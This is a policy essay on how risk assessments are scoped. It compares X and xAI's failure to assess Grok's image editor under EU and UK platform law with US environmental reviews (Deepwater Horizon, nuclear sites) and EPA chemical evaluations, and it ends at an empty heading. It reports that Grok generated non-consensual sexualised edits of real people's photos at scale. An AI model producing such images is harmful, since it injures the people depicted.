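X had a second set of duties under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess systemic risks from their service and its "related systems", including how people use the service. The term "systemic risk" also appears in the AI Act, but here it has nothing to do with a model's capabilities. The DSA lists four groups of risks:

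- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as dignity, privacy and the rights of the child
- negative effects on public debate, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

Non-consensual sexual images clearly belong in the first, second and fourth groups. The law sets no minimum number of deaths, although platforms must take severity and probability into account. A platform can't remove a group from the list the way OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

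Platforms must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before they launch a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The second duty exists because a yearly report can come months too late. But the platform is the first to judge whether a feature's impact is likely to be critical, so a company that hasn't thought about a danger may not realise that an assessment is due. An editor that alters photographs of real people and posts them publicly should have been easy to recognise as a feature that needed one.

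### The Commission's case

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the DSA on 26 January 2026, when it could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names three kinds of risk that X may have failed to assess and reduce: illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. It adds that these risks "seem to have materialised".

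The Commission is also examining whether X prepared a separate risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them, and whether it sent that report to the Commission. The Commission has not announced a finding that the report was missing. But officials presumably knew when they opened the case whether they had received one, because X would have had to send it to them.

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, although the chatbot was built into the platform. Vergnolle calls this a scoping problem. She examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X's service or a related system. X should have assessed Grok in either case, though it might argue that Grok is a separate product.

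By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced a decision. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* lists only two fines under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025 and €200 million for the shopping site Temu. X's fine came before the surge and belongs to a separate case. In July the Commission accepted an action plan from X, but the plan covered transparency and researchers' access to data. A fine in the Grok case could reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

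### Ofcom's case

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, acted two weeks before the Commission. It wrote to X on 5 January and opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. Part of the investigation concerns risk assessment. Platforms must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, and must update the assessment before any significant change to the service (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). This trigger is broader than the one in the EU's DSA, which requires a likely critical impact.

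Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open in October. The regulator had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content and would next decide whether it had grounds for a provisional finding against the company. It had set aside X's duties to protect children from harmful content, such as pornography. Ofcom said that X had fixed the faults it found there and that a narrower case would move faster. It made no finding on those duties and said it might return to them.

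### Out of scope, or known and poorly controlled?

One explanation for the surge is that nobody had included the risk in the scope of an assessment. xAI's framework had no category for it, and X's reports to the Commission did not mention Grok. On this account, no one had asked for a test, so the companies had no results to act on.

The other explanation is that the companies knew about the danger and controlled it badly. X did assess child sexual abuse material in one of its reports, where it called the subject a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate. Vergnolle also cites internal documents that reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In her view, the company removed Grok's guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Courts and regulators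 have not yet confirmed this, but the danger was not obscure, since websites for making such fakes had existed for years.

The documents support a combination of the two. X left Grok out when it assessed the harm, and xAI did not consider the harm when it assessed Grok. A "low risk" rating may have been defensible when offenders had to supply their own images, but not once the platform itself could generate new ones on request. X could not have noticed that difference while its assessment excluded Grok.

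Before the launch, staff could have measured this risk by asking Grok's image editor to undress consenting adults in photographs and counting how often it complied. Difficulty of measurement is therefore not a reasonable excuse here, as it is for persuasion. Staff could not have run the same test with images of children, because British law, for example, forbids possession of such images even when they are artificial. But a high rate of compliance for adults would have been enough warning. If staff did run this test and the company launched the feature anyway, it failed to control the risk. The records that Ofcom has demanded from X may show whether this happened.

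Scoping also cannot explain what happened after 31 December. By the first days of January the company could see the images on its own network, so the problem from then on was its response. It eventually restricted access to paying users, which shows that it had a quick way to reduce the number of images.

A case against Meta concerns the second failure without the first. In early December 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta had underestimated the likelihood of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The risk was in scope from the start, since Meta had acknowledged it in four annual reports. But according to the Commission, the reports barely changed and did not assess tactics that scammers reuse at scale, such as AI-made videos of celebrities. Meta rejects the findings. The case suggests that naming a risk achieves little unless someone updates the analysis,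 and that the Commission is willing to challenge a weak analysis as well as a missing one.

### Whether frontier frameworks should cover such harm

There is a good case for leaving sexual images to platform law and criminal law. Much weaker tools can produce them, so the danger is not specific to the most capable models. The scale of the surge came largely from X's reach and the feature's ease of use, which platform regulators are better placed to judge. Criminal law covers the people who make and share the images, and it applies even when there is only one victim, whereas a framework built around catastrophes applies only when there are dozens or thousands. A longer list of risks would also leave developers less time for pathogens and cyberattacks, which no platform regulator assesses.

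This division leaves a gap between the laws. Suppose a man in Leeds wants a fake nude of a colleague. If he asks Grok's account on X, the picture appears on a platform that Ofcom regulates, and X should have assessed the risk. If he uses the separate Grok app instead, the same developer's technology may produce the same picture, but Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find through search. Ofcom could only consider whether the service had proper age checks for pornography.

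Criminal law covers part of this gap. Sharing such an image was already illegal in Britain, but creating or requesting one became illegal only on 6 February 2026, about a month after the surge. Criminal law also works mainly through prosecutions after the event, which is a poor match for a system that produced millions of images in nine days, and it doesn't require the developer to test anything beforehand.

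Common ownership makes the gap worse. If X had licensed an image editor from an unrelated company, its lawyers would probably have asked which requests the editor would block, and the supplier would have wanted to know how X planned to use it. Teams within one group don't have to ask each other these questions, and each can assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Common ownership could also have helped, since xAI controlled both the model and the platform where people used it and could have tested them together, but neither xAI's framework nor X's reports assigned that testing to anyone.

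Later changes have closed some of the gaps for this harm. Britain's data-protection regulator is investigating both X and xAI, including how xAI developed Grok. An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect in early December 2026. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported in October that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users from making, viewing or sharing pornographic content with the standalone chatbot.

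The company has also changed its framework. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) adopted the EU Code's four specified risks and acknowledged that harms may affect fundamental rights. Sexual images are not among the four, although the Code's examples of possible risks include child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The most useful addition is a rule that new tests may follow if a model's "use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk". Adding a photo editor to X would fit that description well, but the rule allows new tests without requiring them, and it applies only to risks the company has already classed as systemic.

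A developer can fix this without treating fake nudes the way it treats nerve agents, as long as its framework names the policy that covers fake nudes and the people who test for them before a launch. Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the Grok case to define a "related system", so that platforms can no longer choose to leave built-in services out of their risk assessments. X's assessments would then have to cover every version of Grok inside X, but the change would not reach a chatbot that people use entirely on its own.

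## Environmental review in the United States

X left Grok out of its risk assessments without consulting anyone outside the company. By contrast, from 1979 until 2025, binding rules required US federal agencies to settle the scope of a major environmental review in public, and opponents could challenge the result in court. The term "scoping" comes from these rules. The process failed seriously in the reviews before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, and critics have long complained that scoping makes reviews too broad and too slow.

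### The procedure of 1978

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) is short and leaves most of the procedure open. Agencies at first set their own procedures, and the 1978 rules replaced some seventy sets of agency regulations, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Implementation of Procedural Provisions* (1978). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 40 CFR V* (2002) sets out the procedural steps.

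An agency that had decided to write an environmental impact statement first published a notice of intent in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette. The notice described the project and possible alternatives, explained how scoping would work and named someone to contact. The agency then had to invite affected federal, state and local agencies, affected Indian tribes, the project's backer and other interested people to take part. Federal agencies with legal authority over part of the project had to participate when asked, including in scoping, according to guidance in the Federal Register (1983).

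*Reinvigorating the NEPA Process* describes draft rules that would have required a public meeting, but the final rules left it optional. The Council on Environmental Quality (1981) later explained that it had set few requirements because open scoping was new and it wanted agencies to experiment.

The agency then chose the significant issues to study in depth. It could set the others aside with a brief explanation or a reference to an earlier review. Significance depended on an effect's context (where and on whom it would fall) and its intensity (how severe it would be). The rules listed ten factors for judging intensity, including public health, endangered species and the degree to which the effects were "highly uncertain or involve unique or unknown risks". Agencies therefore had more reason to study a danger if it was poorly understood, whereas Cohere and Anthropic gave immature science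 as a reason to leave risks out. The rules also barred agencies from making an effect look insignificant by "breaking it down into small component parts", which in principle addressed the boiling-frog problem.

Suppose a federal agency plans a bypass around a small town, and a fishing club responds to the notice by warning that road salt will wash into a trout stream. The agency can study the salt or briefly explain that the road will drain away from the stream. After the agency publishes its draft statement, the club has at least 45 days to object that the drainage map is wrong. The agency must respond in the final statement, even if only to explain why the objection needs no further work, and the club can then sue. Outsiders have no comparable way to challenge a frontier developer that leaves a risk out of its framework.

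Secret projects were still subject to at least part of the procedure. An agency could put the classified parts of an environmental impact statement in an annex so that the public could read the rest. By contrast, the White House withheld its framework for testing AI models even though the framework was unclassified.

The main weakness was that the agency still made the final choice, and it was often the same body that wanted the road.

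### Categorical exclusions

Most federal decisions never reach scoping. An agency can define a class of actions that normally have no significant effect, individually or cumulatively, and exempt the whole class from detailed review through a categorical exclusion. This makes sense for repainting an office or renewing a routine permit, since repeated studies of either would add little information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that categorical exclusions made up about 95% of NEPA reviews and full impact statements less than 1%.

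Under the 1978 rules, the public could comment when an agency created an exclusion, but the agency did not have to invite comment again each time it used one. As a safeguard, the agency had to check for "extraordinary circumstances", in which a normally harmless kind of action might do significant damage. This check could be the only point at which anyone considered whether a particular project belonged in the excluded class. An exclusion can also become outdated if the activity changes while its legal description stays the same.

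### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, killing eleven workers. It was working on BP's Macondo well, in nearly 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. In *The 2010 Oil Spill*, a report for Congress, Alexander (2011) puts the leak at about 4.9 million barrels, of which 4.1 million entered the Gulf.

The regulator, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), had approved BP's exploration plan a year earlier under a categorical exclusion from the 1980s. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) reproduces the exclusion, which covered exploration plans in the central and western Gulf except in "relatively untested deepwater" or where the operator used new or unusual technology.

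MMS had some basis for thinking that deep water was no longer untested. Companies had drilled at least 330 Gulf wells in more than 1,000 feet of water by 1986, and 3,754 by 2010. But that count includes wells in much shallower water than Macondo's, and the growth in deepwater drilling was also a reason to ask whether an exclusion from the 1980s still made sense. A second exclusion covered the drilling permit if the well was described in an approved plan, and that plan was itself exempt.

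Alexander notes that the same plan would probably have received closer scrutiny in the eastern Gulf, and that no court had reviewed MMS's use of the exclusion. The law also gave the agency only 30 days to decide on an exploration plan.

MMS had written three broader reviews before it approved the plan. Together with BP's own filings, they show how differently people working on the same stretch of sea imagined a large spill:

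| Document | Spill considered |
|---|---|
| Impact statement for the national leasing programme, April 2007 | 1,500 barrels from a platform, 4,600 from a pipeline |
| Impact statement for Gulf lease sales, April 2007 | Over 1,000 barrels and over 10,000 barrels |
| Assessment of the sale that included BP's tract, October 2007 | No new analysis |
| Exclusion review of BP's plan, 2009 | No analysis |
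| BP's exploration plan, 2009 | Worst case of 162,000 barrels a day |
| BP's spill response plan | Claimed capacity for 300,000 barrels a day |
| Actual spill, 2010 | Up to about 62,000 barrels a day, 4.1 million barrels into the Gulf |

At its highest estimated rate, the well leaked 1,500 barrels in about 35 minutes. The 2007 statement for the national programme had concluded that a deepwater spill of that size was unlikely to reach places where it could do serious harm, such as turtle nesting beaches. Alexander found no attempt in the statement to consider a larger spill.

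BP's estimate of the worst daily flow was more than twice the actual rate, so MMS already had a figure that showed how severe a spill could be. One office compared that figure with BP's response plan, but other staff carried out the environmental review, and the figure never appeared in the environmental documents.

MMS based its expectations on spills in US waters since 1964, so its probability analysis left out Ixtoc I, a Mexican well that blew out in 1979 and leaked 10,000 to 30,000 barrels a day for nine months. MMS analysts knew about the accident, because they cited it when describing what oil does to turtles and birds.

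MMS staff had also warned in a 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling that stopping a blowout might take up to 120 days, and they recommended more research. The officials who approved the assessment called an undersea release "a very low-probability event" and decided that none of the research was urgent enough to delay drilling decisions.

The last factor was tiering, in which an agency covers general matters in a broad statement and later, narrower reviews refer back to it. The exclusion review of BP's plan contained no analysis of blowouts because the lease-sale documents had dealt with them. The October 2007 assessment relied on the broader statement for Gulf sales. When environmental groups challenged the national programme, a federal appeals court said the challenge was too early and suggested raising the matter at the leasing stage. Each step was defensible, but together they meant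 that no environmental review examined a major blowout at this particular well.

### The findings and what changed

In its August 2010 report, the Council on Environmental Quality found that tiering at MMS was "not transparent" and that the agency relied on protective measures in its broad reviews without consistently carrying them into later documents. The Council did not judge whether any individual analysis had been adequate, partly because of pending lawsuits. It recommended that reviews analyse unlikely but catastrophic spills, that officials reconsider the exclusions, and that Congress remove the 30-day limit.

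In January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called the breakdown of environmental review "systemic" and blamed tiering, categorical exclusions, the lack of a handbook for staff and the size of the lease sales. The 2007 environmental impact statement for the Gulf covered more than 87 million acres, which made it hard to say anything useful about a single well.

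A better scope would probably not have prevented the explosion. The commission lists nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo, and they concerned matters such as cement tests and pressure readings, which an environmental review was unlikely to cover. But a better scope might have shortened the spill. The commission found that the industry had spent billions on drilling technology and "essentially nothing" on ways to deal with a foreseeable disaster. That gap would have been harder to overlook if a review had assumed a spill of millions of barrels.

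Regulators made some corrections quickly, and in June 2010 MMS's successor began requiring operators to submit blowout scenarios and worst-case estimates with their plans. In August the Department of the Interior's *Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited* (2010) announced that, while officials reviewed the exclusions, they would apply only to activities with limited environmental risk. The head of the new bureau told staff not to use the exclusions for deepwater drilling like Deepwater Horizon's, even after a temporary ban on such drilling ended. Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI curbs use of CXs offshore in wake of CEQ report* reported that the department also planned a supplemental impact statement for the Gulf to inform later leasing decisions.

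The department had changed its practice, however, without repealing the exclusions. BOEM, the bureau that now manages offshore leasing, still listed them after opening its review. In Earthjustice's *Gulf and environmental groups call on interior department*, campaigners asked officials to stop relying on the Gulf exclusion, which was by then more than four decades old. An instruction to staff is a fragile correction because the next director can easily withdraw it.

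### Worst cases and credible evidence

MMS reviewed the Gulf leases under a rule that expressly covered unlikely catastrophes. The original 1978 rule had gone further, requiring an agency that lacked important information and could not obtain it at a reasonable cost to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), an appeals court applied this requirement to a proposed oil port in Galveston Bay, Texas, and required the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo in the bay.

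Critics objected that a worst case has no natural limit. They argued that someone can always make a scenario worse, for example by adding a hurricane to a shipwreck, and that an agency required to analyse every such suggestion would fill its statement with speculation. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality replaced the worst-case requirement. Agencies now had to consider catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", as long as the analysis rested on credible scientific evidence and not on pure conjecture. An agency that lacked information had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible evidence and give its own evaluation.

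The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort in Washington State and was unsure how it would affect a herd of mule deer. A lower court had ordered a worst-case analysis, but the justices unanimously reversed, holding that NEPA itself does not require one. They noted that the new rule kept the duty to describe "a remote, but potentially severe impact" but based that duty on scientific opinion. The council quoted this passage in its 2010 report.

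The 1986 rule sets a better limit on how far a review must go than the old rule did, but it is harder to apply to new technologies, which have no accident record to provide evidence. The Frontier Model Forum's test for AI risks has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which unlikely paths to extreme harm are believable.

Before the Macondo blowout, MMS had evidence of the risk from the Ixtoc spill, its own assessment from 2000 and BP's worst-case figure. It still decided that a catastrophic spill was not reasonably foreseeable because the US record contained nothing comparable. That decision is hard to reconcile with a rule that explicitly mentioned low-probability catastrophes. The earlier duty to analyze the worst case might have made BP's figure harder to ignore, but it applied only where important information was missing, so an agency confident in its spill statistics could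 have avoided it too.

### Terrorist attacks on nuclear sites

Accident statistics are even less useful for assessing the risk of a deliberate attack. After September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to consider terrorism in its environmental reviews, and two appeals courts disagreed about whether the law allowed this.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a local group challenged the approval of a storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had excluded terrorist attacks from its environmental review. It argued that an attack was too far removed from the consequences of licensing the site, that nobody could calculate the probability of an attack, that the National Environmental Policy Act no longer required a worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place to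 discuss secret security information.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected all four. The court found it inconsistent for the NRC to call an attack remote and speculative while working hard to protect nuclear sites against one. The judges reasoned that an agency can assess a risk without a precise number, and that asking it to consider a real threat is different from demanding that it analyze the worst imaginable case. Secrecy might limit what the NRC published, but it did not excuse the agency from doing the analysis.

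The Third Circuit disagreed in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009), a case about renewing the Oyster Creek reactor's licence. It held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the agency's decision, and that a terrorist's crime breaks that link because the NRC cannot control who hijacks an aeroplane. The court added that the agency had already studied severe reactor accidents and found that the effects of sabotage would be no worse.

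The second point is a respectable reason for an exclusion because it refers to an analysis that readers can look up. The causal argument is less convincing. People guard nuclear plants because the fuel makes them worth attacking, so the decision to keep fuel at a site affects what an attacker can achieve there. If AI developers reasoned the same way, they could exclude almost all misuse, since a criminal's choice always comes between the model and the victim.

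The Supreme Court declined to hear the California case, and the NRC considered terrorism in environmental reviews only for sites in the Ninth Circuit's territory. The same hazard was therefore in scope on the Pacific coast but not in New Jersey. NRC staff completed the extra analysis for Diablo Canyon in 2007 and again found no significant effect, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 2011. This outcome is fair evidence for the view that such reviews are futile, but the analysis did give the NRC a finding to defend on a question it had previously refused to examine.

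### What broad reviews cost

Scoping was meant to make reviews shorter, but it failed to do so. Under the 1978 rules, a statement was normally supposed to be under 150 pages, or under 300 for an unusually complex project. The Council on Environmental Quality later found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years from notice of intent to decision, and a median of three and a half. According to the Government Accountability Office, the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement over the decade to 2012.

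Lawsuits add to this. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied appeals court decisions from 2013 to 2022 and found that an average of 4.2 years passed between a permit and the end of the legal challenge. Agencies won about 80% of the cases, so much of that waiting ended with a court upholding what the agency had already done. The delayed projects included wind farms and power lines as well as oil wells.

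Litigation also gives officials a reason to widen the scope. A judge may send back a statement that omits an issue but will rarely object to one that is too long, so cautious officials include the issue. This undermines the original purpose of scoping, which was to keep important effects from being buried among trivial ones. Having courts police the scope of AI assessments could cause similar problems. A developer whose models change every few months could not wait four years for a ruling, and its lawyers would probably recommend listing every conceivable harm, even if none were studied well.

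The figures don't show how much of the delay comes from scope. They include time when a company is redesigning its project, looking for money or waiting for another permit, and understaffed agencies are slow even with narrow reviews. Most federal actions also avoid these delays entirely through exclusions. Still, a project that does need a full statement can easily lose five years, which is a serious drawback when the project would itself have reduced pollution.

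### The law since 2023

Congress responded to these complaints in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023. It gave agencies two years to complete an impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, and wrote the limits of 150 and 300 pages, not counting appendices, into NEPA. Reviews must now cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Agencies need not do new research unless it is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and time are reasonable. Congress also required agencies to ask for public comments on alternatives and impacts in every notice of intent.

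The rest of the scoping procedure stopped being binding in 2025. In January President Trump revoked the 1977 order that the council had based its rules on, and the council withdrew the rules in an interim rule that took effect in April. It has also withdrawn its 1981 scoping guidance. Agencies now follow NEPA and their own procedures, much as they did before 1978, and many of the new procedures let the agency decide whether to publish a draft for comment. NEPA does not expressly require an agency to explain why it excluded an issue.

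In May 2025 the Supreme Court made the scope of environmental reviews harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses railways, had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. A lower court overturned the approval because the board had not adequately assessed the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the refining of the oil on the Gulf Coast.

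All eight justices who took part sided with the board. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that an agency does not have to assess the effects of separate projects, such as future wells and refineries, even if the project under review makes them more likely. He wrote that courts should defer to an agency's choices about scope and detail as long as these fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The other three justices reasoned more narrowly that the board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of what its customers did with the oil, so it had no reason to study those effects.

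The decision reduces the incentive to include everything in a review, since an official who reasonably excludes an issue can now expect a court to uphold that choice. It also takes into account that a railway regulator knows little about refineries. But an effect that arises from several projects together can now go unexamined, because each agency that approves one of the projects can reasonably leave the effect to another. The risk of a blowout at Macondo went unexamined in roughly this way within a single agency. The ruling does not bar agencies from looking further, but courts are unlikely to fault an agency that chooses not to.

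### The Finch ruling in Britain

A year earlier, Britain's Supreme Court had taken a stricter view of a similar question. In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), a campaigner challenged planning permission for an expanded oil site at Horse Hill, south of London. The developer's environmental statement estimated that the site itself would emit about 141,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases over its lifetime. It left out the emissions from burning the oil, which would be roughly 10.6 million tonnes, or 75 times as much.

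In its written scoping opinion in 2018, the council asked the developer to consider the warming effect of the oil and gas that the site would produce. The developer assessed only the emissions from the site, and the council accepted this and granted permission.

The court held by three votes to two that the permission was unlawful. Lord Leggatt reasoned that extracted oil is certain to be refined and burned, so the emissions are an effect of extraction wherever the oil is burned. He distinguished oil from a material like steel, which manufacturers may turn into many things with effects that nobody can predict at the outset. The dissenting judges considered these emissions a matter for national policy and thought a county council poorly placed to assess them. Under the majority's ruling, the council could still have approved the project after considering the full figure in public.

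The facts in Finch differ somewhat from those in Utah, because an oil well produces the oil while a railway only carries it. More importantly, the US court let the agency decide, within wide limits, what a review should cover. The majority in Finch thought the agreed facts allowed only one legally correct answer, so the council had no discretion to leave the emissions out.

In January 2025 a Scottish court set aside the approvals for two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, because officials had not considered the emissions from burning the fields' oil and gas. Construction was already under way, and the court let the companies continue building while they reapplied, but they could not extract anything until the government made a new decision.

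## Asbestos and the scope of US chemical assessments

US courts now give agencies wide latitude over the scope of an environmental review. They have less reason to defer on chemical assessments, because the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) defines which activities an assessment has to cover. The Ninth Circuit relied on that definition in *Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families v. USEPA* (2019), a case brought by environmental groups and a trade union, when it overturned the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) decision to ignore asbestos already in buildings. EPA then assessed the old asbestos and found an unreasonable risk, almost four years after it had finished the rest of the assessment.

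### What the scope has to contain

Congress passed TSCA in 1976 without a procedure or timetable for evaluating chemicals. EPA managed to ban asbestos in 1989, but Courthouse News notes that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban two years later.

Amendments in 2016 added the missing procedure. EPA must now identify the chemicals that look most dangerous and decide whether each one presents an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. It has three years to decide, with a possible six-month extension, and may not consider costs at this stage. If it finds such a risk, it must regulate the chemical so that the risk is no longer unreasonable.

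EPA must publish a scope document within six months of starting an evaluation, naming the hazards, exposures, conditions of use and vulnerable groups it expects to consider. Vulnerable groups, such as workers, infants and pregnant women, are more exposed to the chemical or more susceptible to it than other people.

A chemical's conditions of use determine which activities EPA looks at. They cover its manufacture, processing, distribution, use and disposal, as long as the activity is "intended, known, or reasonably foreseen". The head of EPA determines the conditions of use for each chemical. For methylene chloride, a solvent in some paint strippers, EPA considered 53, according to National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval*.

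In the preamble to its July 2017 rule on risk evaluations, EPA wrote that it might leave out some of a chemical's conditions of use to concentrate on the exposures of greatest concern. It might do this, for example, where the risk was trivial or another agency had already assessed the use. The environmental groups replied that EPA is allowed to identify a chemical's conditions of use but not to drop any of them.

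EPA had a practical point, since three years is a short time to assess 53 uses. But a use that looks trivial by itself can matter to someone who is also exposed to the chemical elsewhere. If a cleaner gets 40% of a harmful dose from each of three products, no single product looks dangerous, but the total is 120% of a harmful dose.

### Why EPA left out old asbestos

Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals to go through the new procedure. EPA announced the list in November 2016, according to *Court Puts EPA in Check on Flawed Toxic Chemical Regulations* by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the groups that later sued.

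In the 2017 preamble, EPA did more than reserve the right to drop minor uses. It excluded three kinds of activity for every chemical:

| Activity | Example with asbestos | 2017 rule | 2019 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy use: a product stays in place although nobody makes or sells the chemical for that purpose any more | Old insulation in a school ceiling | Excluded | EPA must include it |
| Associated disposal: someone will throw that product away | Builders will take the insulation to a landfill | Excluded | EPA must include it |
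| Legacy disposal: someone has already thrown it away | Insulation has been in a landfill for decades | Excluded | EPA may exclude it |

EPA's main argument rested on the grammar of the Act, which refers to circumstances in which people intend, know or foresee a chemical "to be" manufactured, used and so on. EPA read "to be" as limiting the Act to chemicals that companies still made or sold for the purpose in question, or would make or sell for it in future. It also argued that it had no power over chemicals outside that limit. For example, it said it could stop a factory from making a flame retardant for furniture, but could not stop people from using the treated sofas they already owned. Finally, it said that it had little time and should focus on the worst risks, which in its view did not come from legacy activities.

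The objectors answered the grammatical argument by saying that cities know they are using lead pipes to carry water, whether or not anybody still makes the pipes. They also found it odd to treat two identical activities differently because a factory had stopped production. The United Steelworkers union, one of the petitioners, said its members came into contact with asbestos when demolishing or repairing old structures and equipment.

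EPA's argument about its powers is the most sensible of the three, because a regulator gains little by studying something it cannot regulate. But the objectors pointed out that EPA had used TSCA before to protect people from asbestos already in place. The argument about the worst risks is much weaker. Asbestos is a known carcinogen, a lot of it is in old buildings, and EPA could hardly know how its danger compared with other risks until somebody had assessed it.

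### What each side won in court

In its ruling of 14 November 2019, the Ninth Circuit agreed that "to be" refers to the present or future. But it applied the phrase to each verb in the list separately, so the Act covers future uses and disposals as well as future manufacturing. If builders will tear out asbestos insulation next year, that disposal is a condition of use even if nobody makes such insulation again. EPA's discretion to determine the conditions of use did not let it ignore the definition.

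The court sided with EPA on legacy disposals. It reasoned that a substance already in a landfill is not ordinarily going "to be" disposed of again, but suggested that a later leak might count as a new disposal.

EPA also defeated the other two challenges, but these were limited victories. The challengers feared that EPA would declare uses safe one at a time without considering them together. The court dismissed this claim because the rule was too ambiguous for anyone to predict whether EPA would do so. The challengers also argued that EPA had given itself the power to choose among conditions of use, but the court found no such power in the rule's text. NRDC presented this formal defeat as a win in *Trump EPA's Industry-Friendly TSCA Policy Starts to Unravel*, because it meant that the rule did not let EPA choose among uses. That reading is fair for the 2017 rule, but the court only assumed,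 without deciding, that the Act requires EPA to consider every condition of use.

The preamble did mention leaving out minor uses, but the court could not review that passage because EPA had written only that it "may" do so. The passage on legacy uses was definite, so opponents could challenge it. An agency that wants to protect a narrow scope from the courts therefore has a reason to write vaguely, even though readers need to know definitely what is excluded.

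### The two asbestos evaluations

After the ruling, EPA split the asbestos evaluation in two. Part 1, which EPA finished in December 2020, covered only chrysotile. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Asbestos Part 2* explains that chrysotile was the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, processed or distributed in the United States. Part 1 found unreasonable risks to human health but none to the environment.

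Part 2 followed on 27 November 2024. According to its plain-language summary (EPA, 2024), it added legacy uses and their disposal, other types of fibre, talc that contains asbestos, and illnesses other than cancer that were not covered in Part 1. EPA's announcement (EPA, 2024) lists floor and ceiling tiles, pipe wraps and insulation among the materials concerned. EPA again found an unreasonable risk to human health.

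The two findings sound almost the same but concern different people. Part 1 covered people who make, handle or use the remaining chrysotile products, while Part 2 covered anyone who works on or spends time in an old building. EPA's slides on the draft also mention people exposed to fibres that workers bring home. Someone who read only Part 1 could have taken asbestos for a problem with a few imported goods, although Part 1 did not declare old asbestos safe.

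The delay caused by the exclusion is better measured from Part 1 than from the 2017 rule. Part 2 came seven years and four months after the rule, but the evaluation would have taken much of that time anyway. The gap between the two parts was just under four years. Even that may slightly overstate the delay, since a single evaluation of everything would probably have taken longer than Part 1 did.

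EPA was also slow after it lost. It published the scope of Part 2 in June 2022, more than two and a half years after the ruling, according to a timeline in the slides (EPA (2024)). The law allows up to three and a half years for an evaluation, so a new one started on the day of the ruling would have been due by May 2023. EPA finished 18 months after that, under a court order with a deadline of 1 December 2024, according to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization, another of the petitioners (ADAO (2024)).

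Safety+Health's *Asbestos* reported that EPA's next step after the evaluation would be to propose a rule to protect people from the risks it had found.

### Drinking water and 1,4-dioxane

EPA also narrowed its evaluation of 1,4-dioxane, another of its first ten chemicals, but for a different reason. 1,4-dioxane is a solvent that also forms as a by-product in manufacturing and contaminates consumer products. EPA's 2017 scope document left out its production as a by-product, which EPA planned to cover when evaluating other chemicals. The objectors in *Safer Chemicals* cited this document as evidence of how EPA would use its rule. The court answered that they were challenging the rule, and that a dispute over the 1,4-dioxane scope belonged in a challenge to the finished evaluation.

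That evaluation, dated December 2020, also left out drinking water. EPA's reason was that it could already regulate drinking water under other laws, such as the Safe Drinking Water Act. Avoiding duplicate work is normally a good reason for an exclusion, but EPA had not used its authority to set an enforceable national limit on 1,4-dioxane in drinking water.

In November 2024 EPA published a supplement that added by-products and drinking water. It found that 1,4-dioxane presents an unreasonable risk, including to people whose water comes from rivers and lakes where factories discharge it. This correction also took almost four years. No court had ordered it, and it depended on an election, because EPA decided to reopen the evaluation in 2021 after a change of president.

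### The rules of 2024 and 2025

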